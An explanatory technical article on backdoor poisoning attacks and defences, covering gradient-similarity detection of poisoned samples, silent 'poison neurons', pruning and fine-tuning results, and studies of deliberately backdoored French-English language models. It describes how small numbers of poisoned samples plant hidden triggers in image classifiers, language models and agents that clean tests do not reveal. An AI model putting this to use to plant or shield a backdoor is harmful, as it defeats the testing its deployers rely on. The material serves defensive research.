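# Detecting poisoned training data by gradient similarity, and why backdoor neurons stay silent on clean data

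## Backdoor poisoning and the gradients a defender can compute

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker adds a small number of altered examples, called poisoned samples, to a machine-learning model's training data. Each poisoned sample contains a particular pattern, the trigger, along with the label or output the attacker wants. The trained model then has a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the trigger. On all other inputs, the model performs as its owner expects. One family of defences looks for poisoned samples by computing gradients, the derivatives used in training, and finding a group of examples whose gradients point in a common direction.

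Research on backdoors in neural networks dates from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign detector that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they bore a particular sticker. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point. Their attacker ran the training, as an outside contractor might. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set and could only contribute images. About 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 were still enough to plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system that worked more than 90% of the time.

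Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of a command-line agent's pretraining text planted a backdoor that capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal.

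### Ships labelled as frogs

In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) tried to make an image classifier label Ship images as Frog when they contained a trigger. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. They randomly picked 500 of the Ship training images (10%), added a trigger to each and changed its label to Frog. Ship is the base class, meaning the true class of the altered images, and Frog is the target class.

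To a network, such a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. Inserting a trigger changes each number according to the formula

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢpᵢ

where x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each position i. Chan and Ong tried two triggers that sit at opposite ends of what this formula allows. For the first, m equals 1 at a single pixel and 0 everywhere else, so one dot takes on a new colour and the other 1,023 pixels stay as they were. The second is an overlay: p is an entire unrelated photograph, and m equals 0.2 at every position. Where the ship has a brightness of 0.5 and the overlay has 1.0, the poisoned image gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. The outcome still looks like a ship, with a faint second picture laid over it at 20%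 opacity.

The attacker does nothing more after that. The dataset's owner trains a network on it as usual, adjusting the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the total loss on a poisoned dataset as two sums, one over the clean samples and one over the poisoned ones. Training treats the two sums alike and can lower both at once. The 4,500 untouched ships keep their label, so the network still has to learn what a ship looks like. The only systematic difference between them and the 500 relabelled ships is the trigger, so a network that treats the trigger as overriding evidence for Frog fits both groups.

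Chan and Ong trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, on datasets poisoned this way, and repeated the attack with half as many poisoned samples.

| Trigger | Poisoned Ship images | Accuracy on all clean test images | Accuracy on test ships with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% overlay | 500 | 95.2% | 11.3% |
| One pixel | 500 | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| 20% overlay | 250 | 95.1% | 24.3% |
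| One pixel | 250 | 94.9% | 0.5% |

An accuracy of about 95% is normal for this network on CIFAR-10, and an owner who tests the model on held-out photographs will see only that figure, because those photographs do not contain the trigger. Measuring the figures in the last column requires knowing the trigger. The smaller trigger produces the stronger backdoor here. With 250 samples, the dot still fools the network almost every time, while the overlay fails on about a quarter of the ships.

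The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. In the Ship-to-Frog case, this is the share of triggered ships classified as frogs. The accuracies in the table give only an upper bound on this rate (99.6% for the dot with 500 samples), because the network could misclassify a triggered ship as something other than a frog. Success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because they can cover different inputs. Guo and colleagues add the trigger to test images from every class except the target, whereas Chan and Ong add it only to images from the base class.

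### What the defender has and lacks

The threat model defines what each side can do and know. Here, the attacker controls some of the training data but does not choose the network, run the training or alter the finished weights. Guo and colleagues call this partial control, and distinguish it from the case in which the attacker also trains the model. They further divide partial-control attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels. In a corrupted-label attack, also called dirty-label, the attacker adds a trigger and assigns the label, as in the ship example. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples are real members of the target class with correct labels, and the attacker adds only the trigger.

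A person inspecting the data could easily catch the Ship-to-Frog attack, because about one in eleven images labeled Frog shows a ship. Guo and colleagues point out that wrong labels tend to reveal an attack under human inspection. An automatic test is useful when nobody can inspect every image, or when the labels are correct and the trigger is faint.

The defender has the untrusted dataset and can train a model on it without needing to deploy that model. The model may well learn the backdoor, which is useful for a gradient test because a network that has learned to detect the trigger can help find the samples it learned from. The defender can inspect the model's weights and internal activations and compute any derivative of interest.

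Some methods also require a few samples that the defender knows to be clean, though Chan and Ong's does not. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, assume at least one per class and use ten in their experiments. The assumption still varies in work from 2026. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 per class, while in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) the defender has no extra samples. Ten clean pictures per class are easy to collect for classes such as frogs and ships, but harder when the data is specialised or when the trusted samples come from the same source as the suspect ones.

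The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the base class, or even whether the dataset contains any poison. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a CIFAR-10 image with 8-bit colour allows about 17 billion one-pixel triggers, and an overlay can be any picture.

The defender also doesn't know the poison ratio, which is the share of poisoned samples in a stated set. The 500 altered pictures are 10% of the Ship images the attacker started from, 1% of the whole training set, and about 9% of the images now labeled Frog (500 out of 5,500). The ratio within the target class, written ε, determines how much of the Frog class a test has to pick out. Chan and Ong's 10% ratio refers to the base class, while Yuan and colleagues use 10% of the whole dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is about 5,000 pictures, ten times as many.

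A test's sensitivity is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean samples it leaves alone. Some papers call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, or give the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose 5,500 images are labelled Frog, of which 5,000 are real frogs and 500 are poisoned ships. A test that flags 450 of the ships and 50 of the frogs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Even at these rates, 50 poisoned ships remain in the data, and 50 poisoned samples were enough for Chen and colleagues to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a far larger dataset. Missing a poisoned sample therefore tends to do more harm than discarding a clean one.

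### Gradients, ReLU and cosine similarity

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum a through a fixed function g. The output g(a) is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. The final layer turns its scores into a probability for each class. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. For an example labelled Frog, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives Frog a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives Frog 0.01.

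The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that could vary. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if that quantity moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A defender can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to a picture's pixels. If the defender changes the label in the loss to "ship", this gradient shows how the pixels would have to change for the model to classify the picture as a ship.

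Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all these derivatives in one sweep, from the output back to the input. It gives each neuron an error δ, the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's sum a. For neuron j in one layer, feeding neurons l in the next,

δⱼ = g′(aⱼ) · Σₗ wⱼₗ δₗ

where wⱼₗ is the weight on the connection from j to l and g′ is the derivative of g. In words: collect the errors of the neurons downstream, weight each by the strength of the connection, and multiply the total by the slope of the neuron's own function at its current sum.

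In many image networks g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. When a neuron's sum is negative, the zero slope makes δⱼ zero too, however large the weights and the errors downstream. A neuron that is off for a given input therefore contributes nothing to the network's answer, and no gradient flows back through it.

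Three gradients matter for finding poisoned samples, and they differ in what varies.

- The **input gradient** is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, and it measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the loss.
- The **activation gradient** is the derivative of a model output, such as the score for Frog, with respect to the activations of an inner layer, and it measures how strongly each inner feature pushes that output up or down.
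- The **parameter gradient** is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the weights, and it measures how a training step on that example would alter the model.

The three gradients also differ greatly in size. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, which a defender can view as an image. Yuan and colleagues average the activation gradient over all positions in the image, leaving one number per channel, or a few hundred in the last layers of ResNet-18. The parameter gradient of the same network has about 11 million entries for each training example, so storing or comparing these gradients across a dataset is difficult in practice.

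To compare two gradients u and v, the tests use cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths removes the overall size of each gradient, so an example with a large loss does not stand out merely because all its derivatives are large. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around ±0.02, so even a moderate shared component is noticeable. Real gradients are less random because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so the cosines between unrelated gradients vary more.

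Chan and Ong's central claim is that the input gradients of poisoned samples share a direction, the poison signal μ, because the trigger activates neurons that carry gradient back to the trigger's pixels. Those neurons are mostly inactive on clean samples, so the direction is almost absent from clean samples' gradients, and a defender can use cosine similarity to μ to distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones.

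## Why poison neurons stay silent on clean data

Chan and Ong derive the poison signal from a formula for the input gradient, their Proposition 4.1. A pixel affects the loss only through the first-layer neurons it feeds, so the derivative of the loss E with respect to pixel i is a sum with one term for each first-layer neuron j:

∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g′(aⱼ) · Σₗ wⱼₗ δₗ

Everything after wᵢⱼ is the error δⱼ from the backpropagation formula. The proof applies the chain rule once more to carry that error back to the pixel through the weight wᵢⱼ. A ReLU neuron that is off has zero error, so it adds nothing to the sum.

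The same holds in deeper layers. Expanding the formula layer by layer gives one term for each path from the pixel to the loss, and a term is zero if any neuron on its path is inactive. A poison neuron is often in a late layer, where it combines edges and colours that earlier layers compute for every picture. On a clean picture, the earlier neurons are active but the poison neuron is not, so the terms for all paths through it are zero.

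Proposition 4.1 applies to any network of this kind, with or without a backdoor. To derive a poison signal from it, Chan and Ong add two premises, that only the trigger activates the poison neurons and that those neurons have much larger weights than the rest. Silence on clean inputs would keep the signal out of clean gradients, and large weights would make it prominent in poisoned ones. They cite earlier experiments to support the first premise. They support the second by arguing that the network can classify an image of a ship with the trigger as a frog only if the poison neurons outweigh everything in the network that responds to the ship.

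### A classifier with three neurons

Chan and Ong illustrate both premises with a classifier small enough to check by hand. They leave its quantities as symbols, and the numbers below are one choice that meets their conditions.

Each input consists of 101 numbers. The attacker will put the trigger in x₁, which in clean data is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other d = 100 numbers carry the class. Each has mean −η in the base class and +η in the target class, with η = 0.3, and noise of standard deviation 1. Any one of them alone is weak evidence of the class, but the noise in their average has standard deviation 0.1, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

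Two ReLU neurons are enough for this task. The target neuron computes the average and the base neuron computes the average with its sign reversed. The score is the target neuron's output minus the base neuron's, and a positive score means the target class.

The attacker takes base-class samples, sets x₁ to ψ = 6 and labels them as the target class. The first two neurons don't use x₁, so they still assign nearly all of these samples to the base class. A third neuron, the poison neuron, can change this with the sum (x₁ − c)/100, where the cutoff c is 3. On a poisoned sample it outputs (6 − 3)/100 = 0.03, while the base neuron lowers the score by 0.3. The poison neuron outweighs the base neuron if its outgoing weight w satisfies 0.03w > 0.3, so w must exceed 10. The general condition is w > ηd/(ψ − c). At w = 10, noise would split the poisoned samples evenly between the two classes. At w = 20,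 the average score is +0.3, and the classifier labels 99.87% of the poisoned samples as the target class.

| Average input | Base neuron's output | Target neuron's output | Poison neuron's output | Score | Gradient at x₁ | Gradient at each other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, base class | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean, target class | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned | 0.3 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

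The last two columns give derivatives of the score, which equal those of the loss up to sign when the error δ is ±1, as Chan and Ong assume. For the poisoned sample, the gradient at x₁ is 0.2, the product of the poison neuron's incoming weight 1/100, its slope 1 and its outgoing weight 20. At every other position the gradient is 0.01, because only one of the two clean neurons is on and its weights are 1/100 and 1 in size. On a clean input, the poison neuron's slope is 0, and so is the gradient at x₁. The cosine similarity with the x₁ axis is 0.89 for the poisoned gradient and 0 for the clean one.

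Training favours poison neurons that stay silent on clean inputs, because responding to those inputs causes mistakes. With no cutoff (c = 0), an outgoing weight of 10 would flip the poisoned samples just as reliably. But noise would then activate the neuron on half of all clean inputs, and errors on clean base-class inputs would rise from 0.13% to about 1.7%. With the cutoff at 3, noise activates the neuron on about one in 740 clean inputs, and even then the neuron usually adds too little to change the answer.

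Real gradients are much noisier. When Chan and Ong compared individual gradients of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the noise hid the signal, so they extract μ from many gradients at once.

### How much depends on the weights

Chan and Ong conclude from the example that poison neurons have far larger weights than clean ones, here 20 against 1. That gap comes from how they chose to scale the layers. A ReLU network computes the same function if a neuron's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by 100 and its outgoing weight is divided by 100. After this change the poison neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, which is smaller than the clean neurons' 1. The gradient depends on the product of the two weights, which is still 0.2. Rescaling therefore removes the large outgoing weight but does not change the large gradient at x₁, which is a property of the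 function the classifier computes.

Chan and Ong add that other studies have observed larger weights in poison neurons, but their appendix has a placeholder instead of the references. The gap may be smaller in practice because many training runs use weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. For a given function, this penalty is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Ignoring the constants, the lengths in the example are then about 0.45 for the poison neuron and 0.32 for each clean neuron.

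*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) measured the weights of filters in ResNet-18 networks under six attacks. A filter is a set of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image. Most filters that served the backdoor had larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally for clean accuracy. For some more advanced attacks, however, the backdoor filters' weights could be small enough to resemble those of filters the network did not need. A defence that relied on weight size alone would therefore miss some backdoors.

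The size of the trigger also matters. Suppose the trigger puts a faint 0.6 at each of 100 extra positions instead of one strong value, and the poison neuron averages them with a cutoff of 0.3. Noise would turn this neuron on as rarely as before. Its outgoing weight now has to exceed only 1, and a weight of 2 gives a gradient of 0.02 at each trigger position, twice the ordinary 0.01. No single position stands out, but the trigger's part of the gradient has the same total length, 0.2. A test that compares whole gradient directions can therefore detect a faint overlay as well as a single dot, while a search for one unusually large pixel gradient would find only the dot.

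### Removing the dormant neurons

Much of the evidence for silent poison neurons comes from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). They rebuilt three published attacks, on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is one output channel, which holds one filter's responses across the whole image. In the face-recognition network, a visible group of neurons was dormant on ordinary faces and active on faces wearing the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses. *BadNets* (Gu and colleagues) had already reported the same pattern.

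A difference in averages does not prove that these neurons cause the misclassification, so Liu and colleagues tested for causation by removing neurons. They ran clean validation data through each network, ranked the neurons in that layer by average activation, and pruned them one by one, starting with the least active. The results fell roughly into three phases.

1. Pruning removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and nothing changed.
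2. It reached neurons that only triggered inputs activated. The attack success rate fell sharply while clean accuracy held.
3. It reached neurons that clean inputs used, and clean accuracy fell.

Stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4% gave these results:

| System | Trigger | Attack success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
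| Spoken digits | Noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign figure is harder to interpret than the others. That attack had no target class, so any misclassification of a sign with a note on it counted as a success, including mistakes that the backdoor didn't cause.

The experiment is good evidence that neurons with little activity on clean data carry much of the backdoor, but weaker evidence that a dormant neuron is likely to be a poison neuron. Liu and colleagues had to prune between 68% and 82% of the layer before the backdoor's success rate collapsed, and many of the neurons they removed before that point were inactive on every input. A neuron with low average activation may also be weakly active on most clean images rather than off on all of them, and a gradient can flow through a weakly active ReLU neuron at full strength.

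Two later comparisons show that the trigger pattern does not excite the same neurons in every network. *UNIT* (2024) compared activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-18. The selected neurons were far more active on triggered images in the backdoored networks, but the two sets of activations were indistinguishable in a clean network. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) likewise found almost no divergence between clean and triggered activations in a clean classifier. In a backdoored one, the trigger shifted the inner-layer activations of different images in a similar direction, the regularity that a gradient test relies on.

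### Separate, shared or spread out

Later work on image networks supports a weaker version of the premise. Some neurons respond much more strongly to the trigger than to anything else, but they are not always silent without it, and the network sometimes relies on them to process clean inputs.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, studied the sums that go into each neuron's activation function, which bear most directly on the gradient. They defined a backdoor neuron as one whose pruning lowers the network's loss on correctly labelled triggered inputs. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the sums in most neurons had nearly the same distribution with and without the trigger. In a typical backdoor neuron, they formed two separate humps, one for clean images and one for triggered images. Their defence relies on this separation always occurring, and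 they state that it works only when it does. Even then, a backdoor neuron may not be silent on clean data, because the ReLU slope is 0 on clean inputs only if the clean hump lies below zero, and they don't assume that it does.

Another way to find these neurons is to measure how much the trigger changes each one's output. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced the trigger-activated change, the average difference in a channel's output between the same images with and without the trigger. Defenders cannot compute it without knowing the trigger, but researchers can use it to check the criteria defenders use. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing criteria often agree poorly with it, and the criteria it discusses include inactivity on clean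 data. A neuron can be moderately active on clean images and still activate much more strongly when the trigger appears.

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the clean task and the backdoor share filters. They removed each filter in turn and measured the rise in loss on clean images and on triggered images carrying the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised both losses. They call these filters hybrid and assume that each contains separate clean and backdoor weights. A hybrid filter makes a gradient test less effective when clean inputs activate it, because gradients for clean samples can then also flow back through it to the trigger's pixels. Those gradients then carry some of the poison signal, which narrows the gap between clean and poisoned samples.

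The separation can be weak even for the simplest attacks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that the BadNets attack did not produce a prominent difference in the features just before the final layer, and that a leading defence that looked for such a difference could miss the attack. They also made small changes to the weights of backdoored networks, chosen to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. The networks then tended to misclassify clean images from every class as the target class, whereas a clean network changed in the same way made fewer errors and did not favour that class. This suggests that poison neurons can stay silent on clean data by only a fairly narrow margin.

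The review *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says that backdoors often depend on a small set of neurons, but that triggers can avoid leaving a clear signature if they vary from sample to sample or their influence is spread widely. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can also deliberately make clean and backdoor behaviour share the same neurons.

### Smooth activation functions

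Liu and colleagues tested only ReLU networks, and the exact zero in Chan and Ong's argument is specific to ReLU. Many newer networks, including most language models, use smooth functions in its place. A common one is GELU, which multiplies the sum a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Its slope is

g′(a) = Φ(a) + a·φ(a)

where φ is the normal density. The slope is 1.01 at a = 3, 0.5 at 0, −0.09 at −2 and −0.01 at −3. A neuron with a negative sum therefore still passes back some gradient, often with the sign reversed, and this fades only as the sum moves well below zero.

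Rescaling the poison neuron of the three-neuron classifier made no difference under ReLU, but under GELU it decides whether a detectable signal exists. With Chan and Ong's incoming weight of 1/100, the neuron's sum is −0.03 on an average clean input and +0.03 on a poisoned one. GELU's slopes at those points are 0.48 and 0.52, so the gradient at the trigger position is nearly the same in both cases and the signal disappears. With an incoming weight of 1 and a constant of −3, the sums are −3 and +3, and the poisoned gradient is about 85 times as large as the clean one. A clean input whose x₁ is one standard deviation above average still produces a gradient at the trigger position about a twelfth as large as a poisoned sample's. The mechanism can survive in a smooth network if training pushes the poison neurons' sums far enough below zero on clean data.

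Llama language models use a related function, SiLU, whose slope approaches zero more slowly as the input becomes more negative and is still about −0.09 at −3. Language models also do much of their computation in attention heads, which move information between words and have no on/off switch like a ReLU neuron's.

### Triggers inside language models

In language models, a trigger seems to shift neurons' activations more than it switches silent neurons on. *BadActs* (2024) found that triggered inputs moved certain neurons in Transformer-based text models away from their usual range of activation. Its detection score measures the size of that deviation and does not depend on any neuron being silent.

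Three studies from 2026 examine the mechanism in more detail using Gaperon, a family of French-English language models. Its developers deliberately trained the models with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the backdoor uses its own separate components in the model. They copied the activations of individual attention heads from one run of the model into another and measured how much each head changed the prediction. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when ordinary foreign-language text set the output language. Across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six heads, where chance would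 give almost none. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components. Removing the shared heads supported this less consistently. It clearly hurt the model's predictions in German but had no significant effect in French for the two larger models.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Many early attention heads contributed to recognising the phrase, with no head accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten accounting for 20–25%. Detection was selective, since the same heads had almost no effect when the phrase's tokens were scrambled. In the middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognise French labelled the triggered text as English, but interfering with the signal there still disabled the backdoor. The last layer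 then turned the signal into French output, using components that also handle ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues interpret the middle-layer signal as a separate direction in the model's activations, but they caution that the "French" direction is poorly defined in those layers.

If the trigger has its own direction, an individual neuron may be the wrong unit to examine. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. They scored each direction with F1, which equals 1 when the direction is active on every triggered prompt and on no ordinary text. Many directions scored close to 1. The researchers then removed selected directions from the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to. Doing this in the middle of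 the 8-billion-parameter model cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3% and of triggered German from 92% to 0%. Other directions detected the trigger equally well but did not control the backdoor. For example, one direction in an attention layer had an F1 of 1.0, but removing it left the backdoor intact.

Language models also have directions that stay silent on clean data. But the exact zeros come from the autoencoder, whose training rewards them, and Antoun and colleagues obtained their cleanest detectors by raising the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%. The language model has no ReLU on these directions, so Proposition 4.1 does not guarantee that clean text sends no gradient through them. Measurements are needed to determine whether poisoned text produces a distinct shared gradient in such a model.

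## Why training on clean data leaves the backdoor in place

An owner who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the network by training it a little longer on clean examples, but the backdoor often survives. In a ReLU network, one reason is that the backdoor neurons have zero slope on clean inputs. This keeps the poison signal out of the clean input gradients, and it also zeroes the gradients that would update those neurons' incoming weights.

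### No update for a neuron that is off

Let zᵢ be the value that pixel or neuron i sends to neuron j, and let zⱼ = g(aⱼ) be the output that j sends to neuron l. The chain rule gives the gradients of j's incoming and outgoing weights:

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = zᵢ δⱼ

∂E/∂wⱼₗ = zⱼ δₗ

Each gradient is the value passing along the connection multiplied by the error at the receiving end. When neuron j is off, δⱼ is 0, so the gradients of its incoming weights and its constant are 0. Its output zⱼ is 0 too, so its outgoing weights have zero gradient however large the errors downstream are. A training step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. If the neuron is off for every example in a clean batch, the step does not change any of its weights.

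A convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole image, so its update is zero only if it is off at every position of every image in the batch.

In the three-neuron classifier, noise rarely turns the poison neuron on for a clean input. Its average output over clean data is 0.0000038, compared with 0.15 for each clean neuron, so for the same downstream error its outgoing weight receives an update about 40,000 times smaller than a clean neuron's. Even these small updates mostly cancel, because the noise is equally common in both classes and the two classes push the weight in opposite directions.

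### Indirect routes to a silent neuron

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not its neuron is on. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, the fraction is five in a million. In the three-neuron classifier, the poison neuron adds 0.6 to the score of a triggered input, and the backdoor works as long as it adds more than 0.3. At this rate, decay would take about 69,000 steps to halve the neuron's contribution. Fine-tuning on 500 images in batches of 128 takes four steps per pass through the data, so the halving would take more than 17,000 passes.

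Batch normalisation layers can change a neuron's behaviour without any gradient. During training, the layer subtracts the batch average from each sum and divides by the batch's standard deviation, and it keeps running averages of both for later use. Fine-tuning replaces these averages with ones from clean data only. Suppose the poison neuron had a batch normalisation layer in front of it and 1% of the original training data was poisoned. Without the poisoned samples, the standard deviation is smaller, so the normalised values spread out, and the neuron would turn on for about one clean input in 180 instead of one in 740. This strengthens the neuron's response to the trigger at first, but the neuron also receives more gradients from clean inputs.

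In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored malware classifiers by steering their batch normalisation statistics towards those of a clean model. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to almost 0% using 1% of the training data. The method also reverses the gradient on neurons it identifies as suspicious, so the result does not show how much of the reduction comes from the statistics alone.

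Clean batches also update the earlier layers, which are active on every image. A poison neuron deep in the network takes its inputs from those layers, so the updates can shift its sum until the neuron turns on for clean images or no longer turns on for the trigger. Fine-tuning can also cancel a poison neuron's effect without changing the neuron itself. In the small classifier, doubling the base neuron's output from 0.3 to 0.6 would cancel the poison neuron's contribution.

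### Trigger directions that clean inputs never use

In the first layer, the trigger can keep its weights even when the neuron is on. There zᵢ is simply the pixel value xᵢ, so each example changes the neuron's list of incoming weights by some multiple of the image itself. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of clean training images:

Δwⱼ = Σₙ cₙ xₙ

The set of all such sums is called the span of the training images. If a trigger direction t is perpendicular to every clean image, then t · xₙ = 0 for each one, so t · Δwⱼ = 0. The neuron responds to t exactly as before. This argument does not depend on the activation function, so it also holds for GELU.

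In the simplest case, a pixel is black (zero) in every clean image, so its weights receive no gradient. Photographs rarely share such a pixel, but a small clean set still leaves many other directions in input space unused. For example, 500 CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 of the 3,072 dimensions. A trigger usually lies partly inside this span, and fine-tuning can change the network's response to that part.

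The protection is weak in convolutional networks. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has only 27 incoming weights, and one image supplies about a thousand patches, so the patches from even a few images normally span every direction. Weight decay also shrinks the part of the weights outside the span. Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately, can move weights in directions outside the span.

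In a language model, the first layer looks up a separate row of weights, the embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the clean text never contains a rare trigger token, no gradient reaches that token's row through the input. Some models also use these rows to predict the next token, which sends gradients to all of them. In either case, changes to later layers can still alter how the model reacts to the token.

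### Silent neurons or small losses

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues argued that clean data does not activate backdoor neurons, so the gradients of those neurons are close to 0 and fine-tuning barely changes them. Their remedy was to prune first and then fine-tune. The table gives attack success rates for the three systems they used to test pruning.

| System | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
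|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation, but the face-recognition result does not. The face-recognition network had a clearly visible group of dormant neurons, yet fine-tuning alone removed its backdoor. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning should work better against attacks that make the backdoor share neurons with clean behaviour. It did on traffic signs, where attack success fell from 89.9% to 41.9%. On speech, attack success fell only from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than for the ordinary backdoor.

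*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation. A well-trained network already classifies clean data correctly, so its loss is small and fine-tuning changes its weights little. With cross-entropy, the error at each output score is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the error there is only −0.01, and the gradients backpropagated from it are correspondingly small.

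Their mathematics contains both explanations. They approximate the network as linear in its weights, so that training on a clean set C changes its output on other inputs X by

J(X) J(C)ᵀ [J(C) J(C)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ r

Here J holds the parameter gradients of the network's output, λ is a stabilising constant, and r is the residual, the labels minus the current predictions. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that r is small, but the formula also multiplies r by J(X)J(C)ᵀ, the overlap between the parameter gradients of the two sets. If X consists of triggered images, poison neurons that are silent on clean data contribute nothing to that overlap. The rest of the network does contribute, because a triggered ship still shares many features with a clean one.

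Other evidence is mixed. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) also suggests that fine-tuning makes only minor changes because the model already fits the clean samples. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), that paper found that weight sizes changed little after fine-tuning. Small changes throughout the network support the small-loss explanation, although the poison neurons may have changed even less. But *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) measured loss for four attacks along the path from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and found that clean loss fell steadily while backdoor loss stayed low. The networks therefore kept the backdoor even though they were still learning from clean data.

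An experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to separating the two explanations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 triggered images, reaching 92% accuracy and 99% attack success. They then trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images, mislabelling 100 of them in one run, 200 in the next, and so on up to all 1,000. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero, with attack success falling slightly faster. Large errors on clean images can therefore disable a backdoor. However, they measured the network's behaviour and not its neurons, so the damage may have been in later layers that both tasks use.

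A more direct test would measure each neuron's gradients before any update. Researchers who know the trigger can identify the poison neurons and compare their weight gradients on a clean batch with those of clean neurons in the same layer. They can then give the same images wrong labels to raise the loss, and measure again. If silence is the cause, the poison neurons' gradients will stay near zero while the clean neurons' gradients grow. If small loss is the cause, the gradients of both groups will start small and grow together.

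### Supplying the missing gradient

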